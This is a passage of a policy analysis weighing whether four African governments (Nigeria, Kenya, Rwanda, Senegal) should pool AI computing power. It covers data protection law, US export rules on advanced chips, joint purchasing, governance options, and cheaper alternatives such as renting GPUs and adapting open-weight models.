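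The finished model is a bigger concern. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, especially passages that appeared many times, and repeating text is one way to make up for the shortage of it in African languages. All four sites would have a copy of a model that might reveal a Kenyan patient's name. In December 2024 the European Union's data protection authorities decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. It is unclear whether any of the four African regulators has taken a position. The partners should probably remove names, telephone numbers and similar details before training, then test whether the model reveals any that remain.

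Keeping data at home also conflicts with the partners' need to inspect it for hidden propaganda. If a Senegalese inspector opened Kenyan records from Dakar, Kenya's regulator would probably treat that as a transfer out of the country. The agreement could instead let inspectors visit each site, or let each country's regulator check the data and certify it to the others.

Data law is a bigger obstacle to job sharing, because the whole dataset has to be sent abroad. To handle this, researchers could state in the booking system whether a job contains personal data. Jobs with personal data would run in the researcher's home country unless the researcher had permission to send the data abroad, and other jobs could run anywhere.

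### US export rules

American export rules apply to Nvidia's chips wherever the buyer is. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters also need licences for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three US lists of countries that raise security concerns. Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal are in none of those groups, so a company can ship chips to them without a licence if the buyer and the intended use are acceptable.

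The four are better off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences worldwide, with different limits for different countries. The US government never enforced it, and the November rule formally cancels it. But the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the new list, and the bureau threatens new licence requirements and import restrictions for countries that tolerate evasion.

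The same rule covers remote use, which matters more for a pool. Previously, US export controls did not stop a data centre from letting a Chinese company use its chips over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a licence is necessary if a data centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are based in, or have a parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5, which includes China).

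The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a total processing performance of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. For a GB200 GPU, the figure is about 40,000, so it would take about 300.

A pool for African researchers would not come close to the limit by itself. The risk is that "linked data centers" are counted together. Morrison Foerster defines these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, which describes a pool fairly well. Suppose a Nigerian site in the pool rented 200 GB200 GPUs to a Chinese company and a Kenyan site rented out 150. Each would be below the limit alone, but together they would reach 14 million units and need a licence.

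The agreement should set the same rule on outside customers at every site and require each operator to record where its customers and their parent companies are based. This matters most if the pool rents GPUs from commercial operators, which have other customers. The four governments could also ask the bureau, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, to state when a research network counts as linked.

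### Buying together

A joint order would probably not win much of a discount. The pool would order 14 racks, while Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 for a one-gigawatt data centre. Nvidia's suppliers are raising prices even for Microsoft and Google, according to The Next Web, so four African governments would have little bargaining power.

Buying together has other practical benefits. Rwanda's share of the pool would be less than half a rack, so it could not sensibly buy this type of machine alone. The partners could share spare parts, a maintenance contract and technicians who know the equipment. If they bought the same chips for every site, fast sites would not have to wait for slow ones in joint training. They could also agree to waive taxes on the machines. The standard rate of value added tax is 7.5 per cent in Nigeria but 18 per cent in Rwanda and Senegal, a difference of nearly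 $6 million on $54.7 million of computers.

African governments have made joint purchases before. In March 2021 the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, set up by the African Union, ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. A $2 billion guarantee from the African Export-Import Bank made the order possible, because the manufacturer did not have to wait for dozens of finance ministries to pay. A much smaller guarantee would help with GPUs, since suppliers in a shortage have little reason to reserve them for a buyer who has not yet secured the money.

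A single order would also tie all four countries to one supplier. In November 2026, Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within a week because of a board investigation at the company. Whitehead (2026) pointed out Africa's exposure in *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier*. The partners could buy some chips from a rival such as AMD, but mixing chips would make joint training harder. For a first purchase, it is probably simpler to buy from Nvidia and insist on software that can run on other chips later.

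### The African Union and Smart Africa

The African Union has the widest membership, with 55 states, and its continental AI strategy already calls for African-owned compute, as Ndege reports. But it can't order its members to pay for computers, and its treaties bind only the states that ratify them. The Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force, and GPUs bought at the start of a process that long would be obsolete by the end. The vaccine purchase was much faster because a specialised body, backed by a bank, handled it during an emergency. Starting a pool through the African Union would be slow, but the Union could endorse one and invite other states to join later.

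Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies based in Kigali, launched the Africa AI Council in April 2025, at the same summit that produced the $60 billion fund. The council now leads and coordinates AI policy at continental level, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), and has working groups on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. These cover almost everything the four governments would need to discuss. The council can convene and advise, but neither it nor Smart Africa can bind a finance ministry or change a data protection law.

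On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, a development organisation, announced a group of experts to help the council. The experts will work in short "sprints", each on one question from a working group. Drafting a standard contract for sharing GPU time would suit this format. Africapreneurs notes that the announcement gives no dates for the first sprints and does not specify who will choose the participants.

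### Regional blocs or a four-country treaty

Nigeria and Senegal belong to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), and Kenya and Rwanda to the East African Community. Both blocs have stronger powers than Smart Africa. ECOWAS can adopt regulations that bind its members, collects a levy on imports and has had common rules on personal data since 2010. In 2014, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda agreed to cut mobile roaming charges, and calls between them became much cheaper within months.

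Two regional pools might therefore be easier to set up than one pool of four countries, and the best network links also run within the regions. But splitting the pool would separate Nigeria's GPUs from the two eastern partners, which would defeat much of the purpose for Rwanda. The East African Community also includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, which are in Country Group D:5, so a pool open to every member could not place advanced American chips in those three countries without a licence.

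A treaty among the four could give a pool whatever powers they wanted. Senegal already shares ownership of an expensive asset abroad, the Manantali dam in Mali, with Mali and Mauritania. Senegal receives about a third of the electricity, Mali about half and Mauritania the rest. The three agreed on joint ownership in 1978, finished the dam about ten years later and began to get power from it only in the early 2000s. A finance minister can evidently accept a shared asset abroad if the treaty fixes each country's share, but that timetable would be far too slow for computers.

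Kenya's parliament also has to approve most treaties before ratification, and in Nigeria a treaty has no force in domestic law until the National Assembly enacts it. The four ministries or research agencies could sign a memorandum of understanding much sooner. A memorandum could not override tax or data protection law, or reliably force a member to pay, but job sharing doesn't need those powers. Each country would keep its own machines, and the partners could settle accounts in GPU-hours, adjusted for the type of chip. If Kenyan researchers used 10,000 H100-hours in Nigeria, Kenya would owe Nigeria the same amount of computing.

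To buy computing power or train a model together, the partners would need a binding contract. It would have to state who owns the machines and the model, who may sell access, who decides which jobs run first, and what happens to a member that stops paying. Cutting that member's computing time is probably the easiest penalty to enforce, because the operator could do it without going to court.

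## Would the money help researchers more if spent another way?

Spending $25 million a year on rented GPU time, a few servers in each country and wages for people who collect language data would probably help most African researchers more than spending it on one large training run. Sharing computing jobs among countries compares better with these alternatives than a large training run does, because it serves the same researchers and can start with machines the countries already have.

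### Access, control and skills

The usual evidence on access is that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. The figure comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest article on the UN Development Programme's website, though people often credit it to the UNDP itself. Tsado and Lee analysed how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the network Lee founded, got their computing. The 5 per cent had GPUs at work or could pay to rent them. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits each person's use.

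These numbers cover who had GPUs but not who needed them, and a student taking a first course in statistics can manage with a laptop. The figure dates from November 2024, before Italy's free GPU-hours and the shared machines at Galaxy Backbone. Tsado also has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of Udu Technologies, which rents out GPUs in Nigeria. Still, if half of the 95 per cent never needed more than a laptop, over 5,000 people in this one network did.

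The arguments for control concern profits and the risk of losing access. Meka argues that the gains from AI go to whoever controls the data, compute, models and talent, so much of Africa's share would leave as licence fees and hosting charges. A foreign company or government could also switch off services that run on servers abroad. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, warns that the owners of AI infrastructure could use it for political ends. This worry is realistic because the American rule of November 2026 already restricts which countries' companies can rent advanced chips.

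A pool only partly solves this problem, because a Kenyan researcher whose computing job runs in Lagos depends on Nigeria instead of Amazon. In a May 2025 interview with TechCabal (*NITDA's Kashifu Inuwa sees small language models as Africa's entry into AI race*), NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, asked why a neighbour would trust Nigeria with its data if Nigeria refused to let its own data leave the country. He proposed classifying data so that only some of it has to stay in its home country.

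UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, describes calls for another option, "data embassies", in which a country keeps data in a foreign data centre but under its own law. That could let countries pool demand for computing without giving up control of their data, though the host would have to accept limits on its own courts and police. Local ownership doesn't make a machine secure. According to AfricaNewsAnalysis, the cybersecurity researcher Blessing Ezeobioha presented a framework for Nigeria's shared AI infrastructure at Build 2026 that calls for proof that its safeguards work in practice.

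Tsado and Lee argue that buying time on foreign clouds keeps Africans from learning how to install and run GPU clusters. Ononiwu makes a similar point about users in his interview for Singh and Ononiwu's podcast series. He says people learn to fix cars where parts are cheap and they can borrow tools, and he expects the same of AI. But someone who trains a model learns much the same things on a rented GPU as on a local one. Technicians do need physical access to the machines, but each site has only a few of them. A shared centre would train them in one country, whereas job sharing would give each host country a reason to employ some.

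The best success story is InstaDeep, a Tunisian AI company that bought an Nvidia system in 2018 and that the German drug maker BioNTech later acquired at a valuation of $680 million. Alexander Tsado and Robin Miller describe the case in a World Economic Forum article, and add that an incubator in Tunisia shared a similar system among eight start-ups. One company's success is weak evidence that the machine caused it. Neither case involved a cross-border pool, so they mainly support putting modest machines where people can use them.

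### Small models

"We don't need huge infrastructure to build our models," Abdullahi told TechCabal. He cited Afro-SLM, a small language model that the Nigerian start-up EqualyzAI designed for African languages and for places without internet access. He also pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost models had recently matched much more expensive ones. He warned that if African countries rushed to buy big GPUs, they might soon find that they hadn't needed so many.

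In the same interview, Abdullahi also said he wanted about eight very large data centres, mainly for cloud services. His emphasis has since changed. In early September 2026 he called AI strategic infrastructure and warned against depending on foreign systems, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA cautions Nigeria against relying on foreign AI systems* (2026). Days later he said that Nigeria must control its critical digital infrastructure, according to Peoples Gazette's *NITDA says Nigeria must control digital infrastructure to unlock economy* (2026). This can be consistent with favouring small models, since a country can run them on machines it owns.

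The test results support him on some tasks but not others. The table shows how two sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model scored in African languages before and after Yu and colleagues trained them further on African text, code, mathematics and translations.

| Test | Score from guessing | 4 billion parameters, before | After | 12 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
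| Translation | Not applicable | 36.0 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33 | 34.8 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| General knowledge | 25 | 33.6 | 35.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| School mathematics | About 0 | 9.3 | 14.8 | 24.1 | 30.9 |

The adapted 12-billion-parameter model translated slightly better than a specialised system with 54 billion parameters, but its general knowledge barely improved. The model learned to handle the languages from the training text, which probably contained too little chemistry or law for it to learn those subjects.

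Large commercial models are far ahead on knowledge. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about African cultures, also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model from 2025, scored between 76 and 83 per cent on three text tests in African languages. The adapted 12-billion-parameter model scored below 50 per cent on two of these, the general knowledge and sentence tests in the table. The two teams didn't test exactly the same languages in the same way, but that can hardly explain a gap of about 30 points.

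Even Gemini scored 2 to 13 points lower in African languages than in English, and open-weight models dropped by much more. In English, the open-weight models also scored considerably higher on general knowledge than on questions about African cultures, so language was only part of the problem.

A small model is good enough for a clinic that wants to translate appointment messages into Hausa, but it would be a poor tutor for a student with chemistry questions in Hausa. Pooled computing power would not easily produce a good tutor either, since 1,000 H100s could train a model of only about 34 billion parameters from scratch in three months.

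### Adapting open-weight models

The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. Anyone can download a model like these and start with a far better model than the four countries could train from scratch. The lag is probably longer in African languages, given how much worse open-weight models do when questions aren't in English.

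Adapting an existing model already works with very little hardware. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French telecoms group Orange adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal. The models have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and Orange trained them on one server with two H100s or a single H200. It could find only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text, too few to be useful for further training, so it relied mostly on instructions and answers translated into Wolof with Google Translate. Two native speakers gave 50 of the translated sentences 4.59 out of 5 for meaning.

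Orange trained the models on three passes through a dataset of 109 million tokens. By the standard formula, this would take about 20 H100-hours for the largest model and cost less than $300 at the African rental price. The actual cost was certainly higher, because Orange tried several model families and added a second stage of training.

Lecorvé and colleagues found that the two largest models were competitive with much bigger commercial systems on 63 tasks in Wolof, French and English. Orange built both the models and some of the tests, so an outside evaluation would be useful. But the company has started testing the models in its own customer service, where it hopes to serve several million people, and bad answers would cost it money.

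The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) cites similar projects for other languages, including KinyaBERT, which accounts for how Kinyarwanda builds its words, and InkubaLM, a small model for African languages.

Very large open-weight models are the exception, because adapting them could justify a pool. Lecorvé and colleagues updated every parameter because they consider training a small set of extra parameters, which takes less computing power, less suited to adding a language. Updating every parameter of a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of text would take about nine days on 80 H100s, the fewest with enough memory. None of the four countries, except perhaps Nigeria, has a public machine known to be large enough. One cluster of 100 GPUs, owned or rented, would be enough for all four.

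### Renting GPU time

Reported prices for a GPU-hour vary widely with where the GPU is and who calculates them. Sarah Rees gave allAfrica the May prices below, and the October prices come from the EconoTimes report on H100 rentals.

| Type of GPU-hour | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|
| H100 in Africa | May 2026 | $13.55 |
| H100, world average | May 2026 | $7.32 |
| H100, median advertised price | October 2026 | $3.53 |
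| H100, actual transactions | October 2026 | $2.74 |
| GB200 owned by the four governments and always in use | Estimate | $2.80 |

A researcher in Lagos can send a job abroad over an ordinary connection, so the African price matters mainly when the data has to stay in Africa. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens would cost about $930 at the October transaction price and $4,600 at the African price. The difference is worth paying for medical records but not for text that anyone can download. Local prices may be falling, judging by what Udu Technologies charges.

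Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if they stay busy. Since a GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, the four governments would have to use their chips about 40 per cent of the time to beat the October rental price. A well-run research centre can do that easily, but one with frequent power cuts and no technicians might not manage it.

Renting would also give people access to GPUs sooner. At $2.74 an hour, $25 million buys about 9 million H100-hours a year. If the 10,450 people in the Zindi sample who had no proper GPU access shared those hours equally, each would get about 870, more than enough for two of the training jobs above.

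Tsado and Lee list several problems with donated cloud credits, a common way to give researchers computing power. African users often wait behind Americans for newer GPUs, the credits run out in a few months, and some earlier programmes gave them to people who didn't use them. A funder could avoid most of these problems by reserving capacity under a contract and awarding it in small amounts, with more for those who use up their share. Currency swings are harder to avoid, and African Business lists them among the reasons African start-ups pay more for computing than American or European ones.

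Tsado and Lee also estimate that $1 million spent on cloud computing would give ten start-ups five hours a day on an A100 for two years. The same money spent on GPUs in Africa would give 15 start-ups ten hours a day for at least five years, which is at least seven and a half times as many hours. Their cloud price works out at about $33 an hour, so they probably meant a server with eight A100s. The African site would need more than six such servers running day and night to supply those hours. Nvidia launched its own version in 2020 at $199,000, so the servers alone could use up the $1 million, leaving nothing for electricity or staff.

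Falling prices are another reason to wait. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs $100,000 this year might cost about $8,000 next year for answers of the same quality. The price of a GPU-hour has not followed that trend, and the rent for an H100 rose in early 2026. Much of the saving comes from better models and software, which owners of old GPUs can use too. The fall in costs is therefore a good reason not to train an expensive model that a cheaper one will soon match, but a weaker reason not to own GPUs.

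### Small data centres for inference

Ononiwu would put inference before training. He advises governments to start with a problem and ignore prestige projects with no clear use. He suggests pilots in health, farming and education, along with clean power and computing that serves the public interest. He would judge Africa's success in five years by productivity and public services rather than model size.

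Running a small model for many users takes little hardware. An eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOP for each token it processes. A server with eight H100s, running at 10 per cent of its peak speed, would process about 49,000 tokens a second. If a question and its answer took 1,000 tokens together, the server could handle about 4 million exchanges a day, provided they arrived evenly. One year of the pool's budget would buy ten such servers for each of the four countries and pay for a year's electricity.

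Data protection law and the risk of broken undersea cables are better reasons than speed to build data centres locally. A hospital whose system runs in Nairobi can keep using it when the cables fail. Local data centres would save little time, because a signal from Lagos to Europe and back takes about a tenth of a second, while a model often needs several seconds to write its answer.

The people allAfrica interviewed disagree on where to put such machines. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer, favours small modular centres next to power plants, because nobody would have to wait ten years for a better grid. Snehar Shah, who runs the Kenyan company iXAfrica Data Centres, considers companies' own server rooms expensive and inefficient and prefers large centralised sites, which his company sells. It is hard to see why a government would put up a building for ten servers when it could rent space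 from a company like Shah's.

Electricity prices should influence the choice of site. Ononiwu puts the price in Rwanda at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half of what Nigerian data centres pay to generate their own. That saves 25 to 34 cents an hour on each H100. He puts Ethiopia's price at only 3 cents, but a single national company controls the fibre there, so a site would have no backup if its connection failed.

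These servers would help nurses and farmers more directly than researchers. But most of their questions come during the day, so the same machines could train researchers' models at night. If Senegal's machines were full and Rwanda's were idle, a shared booking system could send a training job to Rwanda.

### Idle racks, ageing chips and Nvidia

Tsado and Miller report that many data centre operators have underused racks and slower returns than expected. They blame uncertain demand and the high cost of GPUs. Their report is worth taking seriously because they support more investment in African compute. But Shah told allAfrica that some markets were already close to capacity. Both accounts could be true if the empty racks are mostly in older buildings that can't cool GPU servers.

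Demand for the GPUs could also fall short of the pool's capacity. Tsado and Miller put Africa's unmet demand for training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. About 270 GPUs running constantly could supply that, and a pool of 1,000 could do so in under ten months. Renting those hours at the October price would cost $19 million, less than the pool would cost for one year. Tsado and Miller don't explain how they reached the estimate or which GPU they had in mind, and cheap access would probably create new demand. Even so, it is hard to justify buying 1,000 GPUs at once based on this estimate.

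New chips could also be outdated before there are enough users. Tsado and Miller expect the market for this kind of infrastructure will take five to seven years to develop. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and by 2025 its successors were two and a half times as fast. But H100s have kept their rental value surprisingly well during the shortage. The governments could limit the risk by buying a few racks first and adding more when the queue gets long.

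Owning GPUs would leave the four countries dependent on Nvidia and, in many cases, on foreign money. Cassava, the African company with the largest GPU plans, was seeking up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors to buy Nvidia chips, according to *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). But most rented GPUs are also Nvidia's, so renting wouldn't end the dependence on Nvidia.

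How easily somebody could take the technology away matters more. A company can end access to a closed model overnight, and a cloud provider can refuse to renew a contract. Chips in Abuja would keep working during a dispute, at least until they needed spare parts. Nobody needs further permission to run a downloaded model, although Orange's Wolof project still combined a Chinese model with American translations and chips. Of the four alternatives, open-weight models on local servers offer the most protection for the least money.

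### The warnings at Build 2026

The heads of two foundations that fund work on technology spoke at the Abuja conference about who should gain from AI, but neither is reported to have discussed the pooling proposal. Melanie Hui, chief executive of Luminate, warned that Africa could supply data, minerals and labour while others controlled the infrastructure and took more of the value, according to a Voice of Nigeria report relayed by EconoTimes.

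THISDAY's *Nigeria Shows Global Tech Giants Are Not Beyond Reach, Says Luminate CEO* (2026) gives more of the speech, in which Hui defines ownership as "meaningful influence" over infrastructure, institutions and partnerships. She praised Nigeria's competition authority for taking action against Meta, and the country's app-based drivers for winning recognition for their union, neither of which required GPUs. She also said that "sovereignty means being stronger together", which a supporter of the pool could cite.

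Hui's warning applies to a pool's products as well as its machines. If the four governments trained a model and let anyone use it, a foreign company could build a paid service on it and keep the profits. A restrictive licence like N-ATLAS's would prevent this, but it would also put off African start-ups.

John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, spoke in a session on Africa's position in global AI, Hashim reports. According to EconoTimes, Palfrey demanded that AI spending show results in health care, disability inclusion and gender equity. A model trained from scratch would have trouble meeting that test, because any benefit to patients would come years later and through other people's products. Clinics using a Wolof system could find out within months whether more patients kept their appointments.

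Palfrey also wanted to preserve less widely spoken African languages. The main collections have only a million or two tokens of text each for languages like Luo and Kikuyu, so this means paying people to record speech, transcribe it and check the transcripts. More GPUs wouldn't help without more text to train models on. Hui made a related point about an Indian project that used AI to predict the start of the monsoon for 40 million farmers. She credited the African expert Rose Mutiso with observing that AI was "the last piece of this breakthrough, not the first."

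### Which objections apply to every kind of pool

The table groups the objections by the form of pooling they count against. The grouping is based on the assumption that joint training and a shared centre would need new GPUs, while job sharing would start with existing ones.

| Objection | Joint training | Shared centre | Job sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or adapted models are good enough for many uses | Yes | No | No |
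| One large run would keep other researchers waiting | Yes | Only if it accepts such runs | No |
| Renting is cheaper unless the GPUs are busy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demand may be too low | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Chips age quickly | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Nvidia still supplies the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers depend on another government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and skilled people are scarcer than GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it costs little |

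The first counts only against joint training, and the second counts mainly against it. The GPU-hours needed to train one eight-billion-parameter model from scratch could instead supply nearly 1,500 projects that each train an existing model on 10 billion more tokens.

Price, low demand and the ageing of chips are reasons to avoid any large purchase, including one by a single country. They matter little for job sharing, which uses idle hours on the chips before they become obsolete. If demand turned out to be low, the governments would lose what they had spent on a booking system and some staff time.

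All three forms depend on Nvidia and on other governments. Job sharing reduces the dependence on other governments because each country keeps its own machines, even if it leaves. Members of a shared centre could lose access in a dispute with the host, even if the treaty guaranteed it.
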